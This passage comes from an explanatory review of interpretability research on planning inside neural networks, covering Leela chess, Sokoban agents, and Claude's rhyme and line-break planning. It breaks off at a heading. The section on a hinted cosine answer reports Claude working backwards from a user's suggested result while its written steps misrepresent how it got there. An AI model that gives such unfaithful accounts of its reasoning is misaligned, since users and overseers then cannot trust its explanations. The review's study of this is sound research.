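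The researchers also measured how often the intermediate solution depends on this link. They counted look-ahead as present in a puzzle if patching the third move's square had a larger effect than 95 percent of the same patches on random squares. This was true in 85.9 percent of the puzzles they could test. They selected 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the link made the right move lose first place in 29.9 percent of these puzzles, compared with 9.8 percent when they cut all the other links in the head instead. When they cut both the original link and a similar one in layer 13, the right move lost first place in 44.4 percent.

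These are lower bounds, because the information may also travel by other routes. They show that look-ahead was necessary for many of the intermediate solutions. But for more than half of the selected puzzles, the experiment doesn't establish whether look-ahead produced the solution or only occurred alongside heuristics that would have found the same move. The evidence therefore supports the paper's statement that the model "computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it" better for some forgotten puzzles than for the whole set.

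#### What the value head predicts

In 97.0 percent of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value head, which predicts the result of the game, gives a higher chance of winning to the position after the right move than to the position after the move Leela chose. This does not show that Leela recognizes the right move within a single pass, because the network evaluates the two positions in separate passes. The researcher makes each move before the network evaluates the resulting position, and so carries out the first step of a search for it.

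On the puzzle board, the value head gives average probabilities of 21.6 percent for a win, 42.1 percent for a draw and 36.3 percent for a loss. After the right move, its predicted chance of winning rises to 75.6 percent. The forgotten puzzles are therefore not cases where one part of a single pass predicts a win while another part chooses the wrong move.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* compares the prediction on the puzzle board with an average over the possible next positions, weighted by the probability π that Leela gives to each move m:

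$$V(s)\approx\sum_m \pi(m)\,V(s_m)$$

Here s is the puzzle position, s_m is the position after move m, and V is the predicted result from the player's point of view. The weighted average gives a 23.0 percent chance of winning, close to the direct prediction of 21.6 percent. If the value head used an internal search for the best move, its prediction should be closer to 75.6 percent. This is probably the clearest evidence that Leela doesn't reliably compare these lines by their outcomes in a single pass, even when its activations contain traces of the winning line.

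### Why a working algorithm need not decide the move

Because the residual stream is a sum, look-ahead can raise a sacrifice's score and later layers can lower it again for unrelated reasons. Suppose that, after layer 13, a sacrifice's logit is 1 higher than that of the only serious alternative, which gives it a probability of 73 percent. If the last layer lowers the difference by 3, the sacrifice ends at 12 percent, even though the look-ahead has not changed. A conventional search program plays a mate once it has proven one, but Leela's network has no step that gives the result of a calculation priority over a general preference.

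Much of the override happens at the end of the forward pass. In 63.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last attention step, so only the final feed-forward part can displace it. That part can't bring in information from elsewhere on the board, which suggests that it reweighs the information already stored at each square.

#### Steering against safe play

The researchers suspected a learned preference for safe play, meaning moves that protect the king and reduce the opponent's threats. To measure such preferences, they borrowed hand-written scores from Stockfish 8, an old version of the chess engine. For a score c and layer ℓ, they calculated the average change in the score over all legal moves, weighted by the layer's probabilities:

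$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m)-c(s)\big]$$

Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers put more weight on the safety of the player's own king and on reducing the opponent's threats.

They then used positions from ordinary games, rather than puzzles, to estimate which direction in the activations would change each preference. The most effective intervention reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13. At the best strength, it raised the share of puzzles Leela solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6 to 92.4 percent. Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7 percent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, and random directions had much less effect.

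This shows that a preference for safe play can suppress the right move, but not that every recovered move came from look-ahead. The intervention also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. It had no earlier solution to restore in those puzzles, so making Leela more aggressive must have helped in another way. Sacrifices and checks are correct far more often in puzzles than in ordinary positions, so favouring them will solve many puzzles without any calculation. Combining the steering with a cut in L12H12 would help to separate the two explanations, since moves that depend on look-ahead should then become harder to recover.

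#### Ruling out the training target

Leela's network is trained to match how often a search visits each move, so it might have learned to reject these moves because the search rejected them. To test this, the researchers ran the search from Leela's training procedure, with its original settings, on each forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1 percent of the search's visits went to the right move, and that move received the most visits in 99.4 percent of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the training target would have favored the solution.

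In 77.5 percent of the puzzles, the output after layer 13 had a lower training loss against this target than the final output, so the last layer made the network worse at its training task in those positions. The researchers think the positions probably never occurred in training. A preference for safe play would have improved the network's predictions in typical games, and the network then applied that preference to unusual positions where safe play is wrong.

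Their experiments with the full program fit this explanation. Given enough search, the program finds the right move in forgotten puzzles, but it needs more search when it starts from the final layer's probabilities than from those after layer 13. In the puzzles the network solves by itself, the final layer's probabilities help the search.

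## Plans inside agents trained to solve Sokoban puzzles

The chess experiments mostly made Leela worse at finding the right move. Researchers studying Sokoban agents have gone further by writing a different future route into an agent's memory and checking whether the agent follows it.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and a box in the wrong passage can block the player from part of the level. These mistakes carry no immediate penalty, and may even earn a reward if the box lands on a target. A player who works out the routes before the first push has a large advantage.

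### An agent trained by reward alone

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether a network could learn to plan without built-in planning machinery. Their agent learns by trial and error. It gets 10 points for solving a level and one point for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses a point for each box it pushes off a target and receives a small penalty for every step. The agent is "model-free", meaning it has no simulator for trying out moves, and training doesn't require it to predict the next board.

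The network, called DRC, has three layers, each of which produces 32 maps of the board with one number per square. To update a square, a layer combines the values at that square and its immediate neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. Before each action, the network runs through its layers three times, making nine successive layer updates. Each run is one internal step. The network keeps the results for its next action.

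Because of this memory, the agent provides weaker evidence than Leela about what a network can compute in a single forward pass. It is a clearer case of a learned planning procedure, though, because researchers can watch its plan develop on the board.

After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99 percent of new levels. ATreeC, a relative of TreeQN with a built-in tree search, solved 57 percent. The training levels had four boxes. On levels with seven boxes, the agent's performance fell by only 3.5 percent, while that of an earlier agent with a built-in simulator fell by 34 percent.

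The agent also did better with more time to compute. Guez and colleagues blocked its actions for up to ten steps at the start of each level while the network kept running on the unchanged board. This raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 percent, but a simpler recurrent network showed no such gain.

Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning only by behaviour, which can't establish any of the five claims on its own. For example, a network that refined a heuristic judgement over several rounds would also benefit from extra time.

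### Reading the route from the agent's memory

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC agent and probed its memory for the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Either value can be "never". Both depend on the agent's later behaviour, so the researchers could label the squares only after an episode had ended.

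The probe reads the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. It has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to work out a route by itself, yet it far outperformed the same kind of probe applied to the raw board. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares hardly improved its performance. The agent therefore seems to store each piece of its route at the square where that piece applies. This is strong evidence for claim 1, that a future step can be read from the activations.

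The probe's predictions usually form connected paths from boxes to targets when they are drawn as arrows on the board. The paths grow over the first few internal steps, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often for several boxes at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, in which two searches start from opposite ends and meet in the middle.

Some paths change after they appear. In one level, the first arrows lead a box down through a corridor to the nearest target. This route is short, but the box would block the corridor, so the agent could never reach another box and target beyond it. Over the next internal steps, a longer route around the corridor replaces these arrows.

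The researchers also changed levels while the agent was playing. When they blocked a planned route with a new wall, the arrows shifted to a way around it in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows shifted to the shortcut in only three of five examples. The researchers suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop looking for better ones.

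Routes form even in levels with no agent on the board, so the procedure seems to need only boxes and targets. All these cases are hand-made levels that the researchers chose as illustrations, and they don't show how often a decoded plan changes for a good reason.

### Inserting a different route

To test whether the agent uses the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They tried to steer it onto the long route by adding to its memory the directions that the probe had learned for each possible answer. Squares on the short route got the direction for "never", and the start of the long route got the direction for the appropriate arrow. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The agent itself had two possible paths in 200 levels, and a box did in another 200. As a control,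 the researchers added random directions of similar size.

| Success rate (percent) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe's direction | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's path, random direction | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's path, probe's direction | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's path, random direction | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Random directions sometimes worked too, though results varied widely between runs. Each level has only two sensible routes, so anything that disrupts the short one may send the agent along the other. But the probe's directions worked much better in every layer. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also changed at squares they had not edited, as if the agent had completed the route they started.

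In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on difficult levels from the standard collection, editing the plan only at the square where the agent or box currently stood. Changing a box's planned direction produced the intended push in 49.3 percent of cases. Some failures were cases where the push would have left the box stuck. The success rate rose to 82.5 percent when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. Changing the agent's own planned direction succeeded in only 7.1 percent of cases, or 20.7 percent when any of the three alternatives counted.

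Once the researchers stopped intervening to favor a poor plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. They suspect many of the failures have a similar cause, because the unedited squares still held the old plan, which conflicted with the new one.

Together, the two studies are good evidence for claim 2, that the current action depends on the represented route. This evidence is more convincing than the patching results in chess.

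### What the agent does with extra time

Bush and colleagues designed another set of levels in which the obvious first push is a mistake. In one, the agent stands below a box, and a target lies directly above the box. The target square is the only entrance to a corridor 14 squares long, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the target earns a point at once, but it blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable.

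After the first three internal steps, the decoded plan is to step up and push. An agent that has to act at this point does so and fails. If the researchers make it wait, arrows for its own future path spread from the far end of the corridor back towards the entrance. Once they reach the target there, the plan at the start changes to pushing the first box right, out of the way, and walking into the corridor. With five waiting steps, or 15 internal steps, the agent solves the level.

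The researchers repeated this in 80 levels for each of several corridor lengths. The agent could solve at least half of the levels with no waiting steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, but it needed two waiting steps when the corridor was 10 squares long and three when it was 14. A planner that extends its route a few squares at a time would show this pattern. A heuristic that recognizes blocked corridors explains the pattern less well, because there is little reason to expect it to take longer when the corridor is longer.

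The experiment also shows that this agent can plan only a little between actions, since the nine layer updates before its first action are too few for a long corridor. However, Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet, a deep network with no memory between actions, so some planning in Sokoban may fit into one pass. In Guez and colleagues' comparison, a large ResNet solved 96 percent of new levels, failing four times as often as DRC.

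Extra time improves plans in ordinary levels too. Across 1,000 episodes with five waiting steps, the decoded plan matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly closely as the agent waited. Bush and colleagues then tested versions of the agent saved every million steps during early training. Versions whose plans a probe could read more accurately from memory also solved more additional levels when given time to wait. This correlation only modestly supports a causal link, because many abilities improve together early in training.

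Taufeeque and colleagues found that making the agent wait six steps raised its success rate by 4.7 percent, while waiting more than 16 steps lowered it slightly. On the levels that the agent solved only after waiting, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait. So the extra time helps mainly by preventing an early push that ruins the level.

The agent had also learned to make time for itself. It sometimes walks in a small circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step costs reward. The researchers recorded 13,702 such cycles and found several signs that most of them serve to extend the plan:

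- At the start of a cycle, the decoded plan matched the agent's later behaviour less well than at the same time step in other episodes, with a score of 51 percent compared with 68.
- The plan grew by 2.03 squares per step during cycles and by 1.37 at other times.
- Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75 percent of the early cycles.
- When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent took exactly the same path for at least the next 30 steps in 60 percent or more of the levels.

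Other agents were trained with an option to stand still, which carried a smaller penalty than moving. As that penalty shrank, standing still replaced much of the walking in circles, while the total time spent on both stayed about the same. Some of the circling may still be accidental, but training seems to have taught the agent to delay a push when its plan is incomplete.

### How the weights extend and abandon a route

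These experiments show that a plan exists and matters, but not how the network computes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the procedure from the network's weights. They found that the plan can be read without a probe, because many of the network's 96 maps each represent movement in one direction. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" map means that the agent will push a box right from that square. The researchers call these maps path channels.

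The researchers sorted the maps by hand into 59 path channels and 37 others. To test the sorting, they erased what each group had stored from the previous step, while letting the network recompute the maps' values from the current board. Erasing the path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, and erasing the others cut it by 10.5 percent. Erasing only 37 randomly chosen path channels, to match the size of the other group, still cut it by 41.3 percent.

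Short-term path channels hold moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term path channels hold moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The agent needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channels store the later push until the earlier one is over, and the network then copies it into the short-term channels.

The weights between the maps extend the routes. A simplified formula for a "box right" map gives the idea, if x numbers the squares of a row from left to right and r(x) is the value at square x:

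$$r_{\text{new}}(x)=a\,r(x-1)+b\,r(x+1)+s(x)$$

The first term extends a route forwards from a box, and the second extends it backwards from a target. The last term, s(x), comes from the board. It is positive next to boxes and targets, where routes begin, and negative at obstacles. The formula leaves out turns, which the network handles with connections between maps for different directions. These connections are weaker than the ones that extend a route in a straight line, so a route continues straight until something blocks it.

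The same connections remove a route that fails. Suppose b is 0.8 and a wall gives square 5 a value of −1 (both numbers are invented). The next update subtracts 0.8 at square 4, and the one after that subtracts 0.64 at square 3. The negative value spreads back along the route and weakens it until another route can replace it.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process in a 20-by-20 level. A route grows backwards from the target and reaches a junction, where it continues straight because the straight connections are stronger. It hits a wall, turns, and hits another. Negative values then spread from the second wall back to the junction and weaken the straight branch. The other branch grows and eventually meets the route coming from the box.

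When the researchers made the values at the second wall positive, the agent didn't abandon the failed branch, and its plan went through the wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. Making that square positive prevented the weakening 85.1 percent of the time in the long-term maps and 48.9 percent in the short-term ones. The second figure is lower partly because negative values have other uses in the short-term maps.

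Among the three main cases, this is the best evidence for claim 3, that a network computes the consequences of a future step and passes them back to the current choice. The connections encode where a push would move a box, the wall signal marks a push as impossible, and changing that signal changes the plan.

The explanation also predicts failure on large boards, because values fade with distance if the connections are too weak. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and it failed simple zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 without further training. Larger factors could leave the plan stuck on a wrong route.

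The researchers found path channels and similar extension weights in four other agents they trained from different random starts. The procedure therefore doesn't seem to be an accident of one training run, but it may depend heavily on a design that stores a map of the board and passes information between neighbouring squares.

### How the network chooses between routes

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search. They found no sign that it held two plans in memory at once, and their probe for a plan's value failed. The benefit of extra time in a level was also unrelated to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine in that level.

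The 2025 study did find that the network can represent two routes at once. In a level where a box can go right and then down or down and then right, both routes appear in the maps within the first internal steps. Short-term maps for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so a slightly stronger route soon eliminates the other. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. When they set the connections between the "down" and "right" maps to zero, both routes stayed active.

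This is better evidence for claim 4, that the network compares alternatives, than the two-line chess puzzles, because the lines in those puzzles hardly interacted before the output. The comparison is crude, though, because a route's strength indicates whether its outcome is a box reaching a target without hitting a wall, but little about how good that outcome is.

In one experiment, the researchers set up a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route, and wrote both into the agent's memory with two squares missing from each. The agent chose the longer route, which reached the end with a higher activation. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short route. The network therefore favours the route that connects first. In normal play this is usually the shorter one, because all routes grow at about the same speed.

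Training would have favoured the shorter route in both cases, since the agent loses 0.1 points with each step. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the strength of a route to a learned value function, which estimates how much reward an action will lead to. They acknowledge that the strength leaves out the step penalty, and that the weights favour some directions over others when two routes are equally good. Even so, they conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, because it has an internal planning process and a learned value function that differs slightly from the training reward.

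That conclusion goes further than the experiments, which don't locate the explicitly represented objective that claim 5 and the 2019 definition require. Several maps mark where the targets are, but these describe the board, not a goal. The network seems to prefer routes that end at targets because fixed weights start building routes there and the strongest route wins. To locate a goal, researchers could edit those weights so that the network starts building routes from another kind of square, then check whether the rest of the procedure delivers boxes there in many levels. Neither study reports such a test.

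Parts of the agent's behaviour also remain unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box, switches to a second and then returns to the first, which saves walking, but Taufeeque and colleagues don't know how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent's starting position by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which route it chooses, even when the change doesn't affect which route is best.

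## How Claude 3.5 Haiku prepares a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues replaced the rhyme word that Claude 3.5 Haiku had prepared, and the model wrote a different line that led to the new word. Similarly, researchers could write a new route into a Sokoban agent's memory, and the agent would follow it.

The main example is a couplet. The prompt supplies the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" when it takes the most likely token at each step. The second line has to rhyme with the first and also make sense. A model could improvise, writing most of the line without regard for the rhyme and then looking for a last word that fits both the sound and the sentence, or it could plan, choosing the last word before starting the line and writing towards it.

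The researchers set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers. They expected to find two parallel paths, one for sense and one for rhyme, that met only at the last word.

### From the sound of "it" to the word "rabbit"

To find the path, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how a model arrived at one particular token. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, developed these graphs on a smaller, 18-layer model. Each node is a feature active at one position in the text, and each edge measures how much one feature directly raises or lowers another's activation. The researchers start from the output token and work back to the prompt. They discard nodes that contribute little and group features with similar meanings by hand, so several features for "rabbit" become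 a single "rabbit" node.

The graph for the last word of the couplet did not have the expected shape. Important parts of it were on the line break, the token between the two lines, which Claude processes before it writes any of the second line. The path runs as follows:

1. Features on "it", at the end of the first line, activate features for words that rhyme with "it" or "eet".
2. The rhyme features activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break.
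3. After Claude has written "starving", the features on the line break activate others that promote writing "rabbit".
4. These raise the score of the token "rabbit".

Other features in the full graph promote words with an "ab" sound, as in "grab".

The features for "rabbit" and "habit" seem to be ordinary word features, not specific to planning. A similar feature for "green", found in another poem, is active on the word "green" in many kinds of text, even when misspelled. Claude therefore seems to represent a word it may write in much the same way as a word it reads.

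As Claude writes the new line, attention heads in later passes can read the plan from the activations stored at the line break. A head can read only the results of lower layers, so Claude has to compute the candidate words well before the top layer.

The graph does not show why the heads attend to the line break when they do. Claude stores other information on line breaks too. Lindsey and colleagues found features for harmful requests on the line breaks after a user's message.

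### Changing the planned word

The researchers tested the graph on Claude itself by changing features at the line break. To suppress a feature, they set it to a negative multiple of its normal value, usually −10 times. To inject one, they set it far above its usual strength.

Lindsey and colleagues measured the effect in two ways. In one set of tests, they kept the second line as far as "like a starving" and recorded how Claude would complete it. In the other, they let Claude write the whole second line again, with 500 samples for each change. The table gives the most common results they report, in percent.

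| Change on the line break | Completion of "like a starving" | Last word of a new line |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81, habit 19 | habit 34, it 34, rabbit 22 |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95, rabbit 2 | it 44, habit 26, rabbit 2 |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | crab, it 7; rat 6; bandit 3 | it 30, others about 1 each |
| Suppress both, inject "green" | green 17, gremlin green 14, rat's green 10 | green 73, sheen 3 |
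| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35, cobra 21 | blabber 5, grabber 4 |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme, inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42, flea 10 | glee 14, see 5 |

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude almost always wrote "habit", although "like a starving habit" makes little sense. The word Claude prepares on the line break can therefore outweigh the meaning of the words already in the line. When they suppressed the rhyme instead, Claude named animals that fit the sentence but don't rhyme.

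The change from "rabbit" to "chimpanzee" is weaker evidence of planning than the results for individual words. A model that stored only the required sound could wait until the end of the line and then look for an animal whose name ends in "ee". A stored sound can't explain the results for individual words, because "rabbit" and "habit" rhyme.

Suppressing a feature at minus ten times does far more than remove it, and odd completions such as "crab, it" suggest some disruption. But disruption alone would not lead Claude to end 73 percent of its new lines with the specific word the researchers injected.

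Without any intervention, only 22 percent of the new lines ended with "rabbit", which shows that Claude had not settled on that word. When the researchers suppressed both candidates, Claude still wrote rhyming lines such as "debating if it was right to snag it". It may have prepared other words, or it may have improvised. When they suppressed the "it" rhyme, Claude wrote endings such as "grabber", which matched the sound of "grab" instead.

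The researchers also varied the position of the intervention, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injecting "green" at one token at a time. They then measured the probability that "green" would be the last word. The intervention worked only at the line break. If the "green" feature raised the score of its own word wherever it was active, injecting it at the end of the second line should have worked too. This is good evidence that later passes get the planned word from the line break, although the test covers only one couplet.

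### Writing towards the word

The "rabbit" features also affect the words that come before "rabbit" in the line. Lindsey and colleagues drew another graph, this time for the word "like" in "His hunger was like". It shows that the same "rabbit" features on the line break activate features for comparisons, which promote "like". When they suppressed "rabbit" at this point, Claude finished the line with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit".

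This is the main evidence for backward planning. It meets Hanna and Ameisen's condition because the representation of the later word helps produce a context that the word fits, such as "like" for an animal or "a powerful" for a habit.

After the researchers injected "green", Claude also wrote lines whose earlier words make "green" fit grammatically at the end. Two examples are "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green" and "freeing it from the garden's green".

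The injected feature might instead influence what the line is about. Some lines mention green without ending on it, such as "delighted by its orange-green sheen". Even without an intervention, Claude sometimes used "rabbit" early in the line, as in "A rabbit's most desired habit". Changing the topic alone would not put the word at the end so often, but it may explain part of the effect. Counting how often "green" appears earlier in the line would help to separate the two explanations.

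The researchers then injected "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The next line ended with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. One poem begins "The silver moon casts its gentle light", which Claude had originally followed with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

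Neither new line rhymes with "light". This fits the order in the graph, where the rhyme helps select candidate words and the chosen word then guides the line. An injected word skips the selection. In another published example, injecting "rabbit" produced a line that ends with "timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the exact word.

The 25 poems show that Claude will usually write towards a word that researchers place on the line break, but not how often Claude places one there itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, Claude may not have planned a word, or the transcoder may have no feature for the word it planned.

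### Two candidates without a known comparison

"Rabbit" and "habit" are active in the model at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues consider this a sign of planning, because the model holds several alternatives and does not merely predict its own output. When researchers suppress one word, the other takes over, just as when they weaken one route in the Sokoban agent, another replaces it.

This is only part of what claim 4 requires. No experiment shows that Claude works out what kind of line each word would allow before it favours one. "Rabbit" may be strongly active because the first line mentions a carrot. The path from "rabbit" to "like" is some evidence for claim 3, since information about the future word affects the current one. But a learned association between animals and comparisons could produce the same path.

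The researchers also write that models use representations of future goals "to select for goal-maximizing behavior". The experiments show that a target word influences the words Claude writes before it. They don't identify a criterion by which Claude scores possible lines, so they give little support to claim 5.

### What the graphs leave out

The couplet was chosen from the roughly one quarter of prompts where the method worked. It shows that Claude can plan a rhyme, but not how much of its writing is planned this way.

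Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it finds may be artifacts of the tools. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, an outside test, found that cross-layer transcoders can discover real structure in a language model. It also found hints that different sparse substitutes break the same computation down differently.

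Because Claude's weights are not public, Jacopin (2026) calls the rhyme result a single-lab observation until others reproduce it on independent models (*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*). Several groups have since tried to do so, including Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) in *What's the plan?*.

Claude can prepare a rhyme several tokens ahead, but another case from Lindsey and colleagues shows it producing a word without planning it. They gave it a phrase whose four words begin with the letters of "bomb" and asked it to put the letters together. In the graph, separate features promote individual letters, and no feature combines them into the whole word before Claude writes it. The output fits this account, because Claude nearly always got the first three letters right but got the ending wrong about 10 percent of the time, as in "BOMBO" or "BOMH".

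### Working back from a hinted answer

Claude can also work backwards from a target that somebody else supplies. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. Claude can't calculate this cosine directly. They also told Claude that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4.

In its written reasoning, Claude gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4, as if it had calculated the cosine first. The graph shows the opposite order. Features for the hinted 4 combine with features for dividing by 5, and together they promote 0.8:

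$$5x=4\quad\Rightarrow\quad x=\frac{4}{5}=0.8$$

The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.76, so a reasonable estimate might also have been near 0.8. To check for this, the researchers changed the hint, and Claude's reasoning consistently ended at whatever answer the hint suggested. On a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, which Claude can calculate, it reached the correct answer regardless of the hint.

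The results of intervening on the features agreed with the graph. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Claude's answer away from 0.8. This is good evidence that Claude chose the intermediate number to fit the final one, and that its written steps gave a false impression of how it got there.

This case is evidence of working backwards from a target but not of forming a plan, so it shows less about look-ahead than the rhyme does. The target, 4, was in the prompt, and some of the information about multiplying by 5 came from the phrase "Multiplying this by 5", which Claude had already written when it produced 0.8. The graph also doesn't explain why Claude used the hint at all, and the researchers describe the example as somewhat artificial.

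### A word that causes a line break

Many documents, such as source code and old emails, have a fixed line width. To continue one correctly, a model has to output a line break when the next word won't fit on the line, which requires information about a word that comes after the break. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

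If w is the line width, c the number of characters already on the line and ℓ the number that the next word needs, the line should break when

$$\ell>w-c$$

In the main example, the lines hold up to 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters, including the preceding space and the full stop. Only eight are left, so Claude predicts a line break.

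Claude receives tokens, not characters, so it first has to count the characters in the current line. Attention heads in the early layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines. Each of these other heads responds most strongly at a different distance from the edge, and together they give a fairly precise estimate of the remaining space.

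The most influential feature in the attribution graph combines this estimate with the next word. Its two largest inputs are a feature that promotes "aluminum" and one that detects the approaching edge. The combined feature raises the score of the line break and lowers the score of "aluminum". Across many texts, features of this type are active only when the next token would be too long to fit. Another group of features makes a break less likely when the word would just fit.

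Near the end of the network, the space left on the line and the length of the next word are represented along nearly independent directions in the activations. A flat boundary can therefore separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from average activations and applied it to real text. It ranked a position that needed a line break above one that didn't 91 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

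To test the counting, the researchers replaced Claude's representation of the character count with the average representation for a different count, which changed whether it predicted a line break. They also misled the counting heads by inserting "@@", a marker that programmers' tools use in lists of file changes. This sharply reduced the probability of a line break from 79 percent, even though the line stayed the same length.

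These interventions changed the count or the remaining space, not the next word. The evidence that Claude uses the next word comes mainly from the graph and from when the features are active. A more direct test would be to replace the feature for "aluminum" with one for a short word and check whether the line break disappears.

Here Claude looks ahead only one word, but it does so within a single pass. It represents "aluminum" and, in the same pass, produces a different token, apparently because of the length of "aluminum". In the couplet, by contrast, it prepares "rabbit" in one pass and uses it in later ones.

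Claude does not seem to check every possible next word against the space left on the line. If it did, the probability of every word too long to fit should shift to the line break. Gurnee and colleagues compared Claude's predictions for the same text with and without line breaks, and the differences did not match this pattern. They also leave open how Claude handles several likely words of different lengths, or a long word that takes more than one token.

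## Whether open language models plan their rhymes

Four studies from 2026 looked for rhyme planning like Claude's in models with public weights, and their conclusions appear to conflict. Maar and colleagues call planning a universal mechanism, present even in models with 1 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen found little of it when Qwen3 models completed couplets. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested 14 models and found only one that depends on rhyme information at the line break. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin could change the rhyme in small models only by intervening right next to it.

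The four studies intervened in different places and counted different things as planning. In the table, B stands for billions of parameters.

| Study | Models | Method | Place of intervention | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, 1B to 32B | Add the average difference between two rhymes | Last word of the first line, or the line break | The last word works in all models, the line break clearly only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B | How often other rhymes appear by chance |
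| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen3 models, 0.6B to 14B | Strengthen or weaken transcoder features | End of the first line | Larger models often switch to the new rhyme, but the words before it fit it no better | Random features, in the simpler tasks |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, 0.6B to 70B | Probes, and activations copied from another prompt | Last word and line break | Only Gemma 3 27B depends on the line break | Activations set to zero or copied from an unrelated sentence |
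| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B | Inject word features; in Gemma, also copy activations from another poem | Every token of the prompt, including line breaks | Features change the rhyme only next to it, and the line break has no clear effect | Random features, and a poem with the same rhyme |

### Changing the sound of the first line

Whether a model improvises a rhyme or plans it, it needs the sound of the first line's last word. Maar and colleagues changed that sound. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each of ten rhymes, such as -ight and -ing. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activations at the last word over 85 lines of each kind and added 1.5 times the difference:

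$$s=1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{new}}-\bar h_{\text{old}})$$

The researchers added this vector at a single token and layer, choosing the combination that worked best. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. The exceptions were the models that rhymed worst to begin with.

Maar and colleagues count this as forward planning because the altered activations determine a word several tokens later. But an improvising model should respond in the same way. If the activations at "brick" encode the sound of "pain", it will write "rain" even if it uses them only at the end of the next line. Steering at this position is much like replacing "brick" in the prompt.

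Other evidence suggests that the rhyme has most of its effect late in the line. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that read from the end of the first line throughout the second. These heads usually contribute little to the next word until near the end of the second line. In four example couplets, the researchers replaced the two heads' outputs in the unsteered model with their outputs from the steered model. This reproduced 59 to 93 percent of the steering's effect on the model's preference between two continuations.

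Hanna and Ameisen traced a similar mechanism in the larger Qwen3 models. Partway through the second line, features that signal the approaching end of a line of verse become active. They direct attention to the end of the first line, and attention heads carry the rhyme sound forward from there. When the researchers strengthened these features near the start of the second line, all but the smallest model produced the rhyme more than two tokens early. When they weakened the features, those models rhymed correctly in fewer than 20 percent of the couplets, all of which they had originally rhymed. A model could use this mechanism to rhyme well without planning the line.

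### Whether the line leads up to the rhyme

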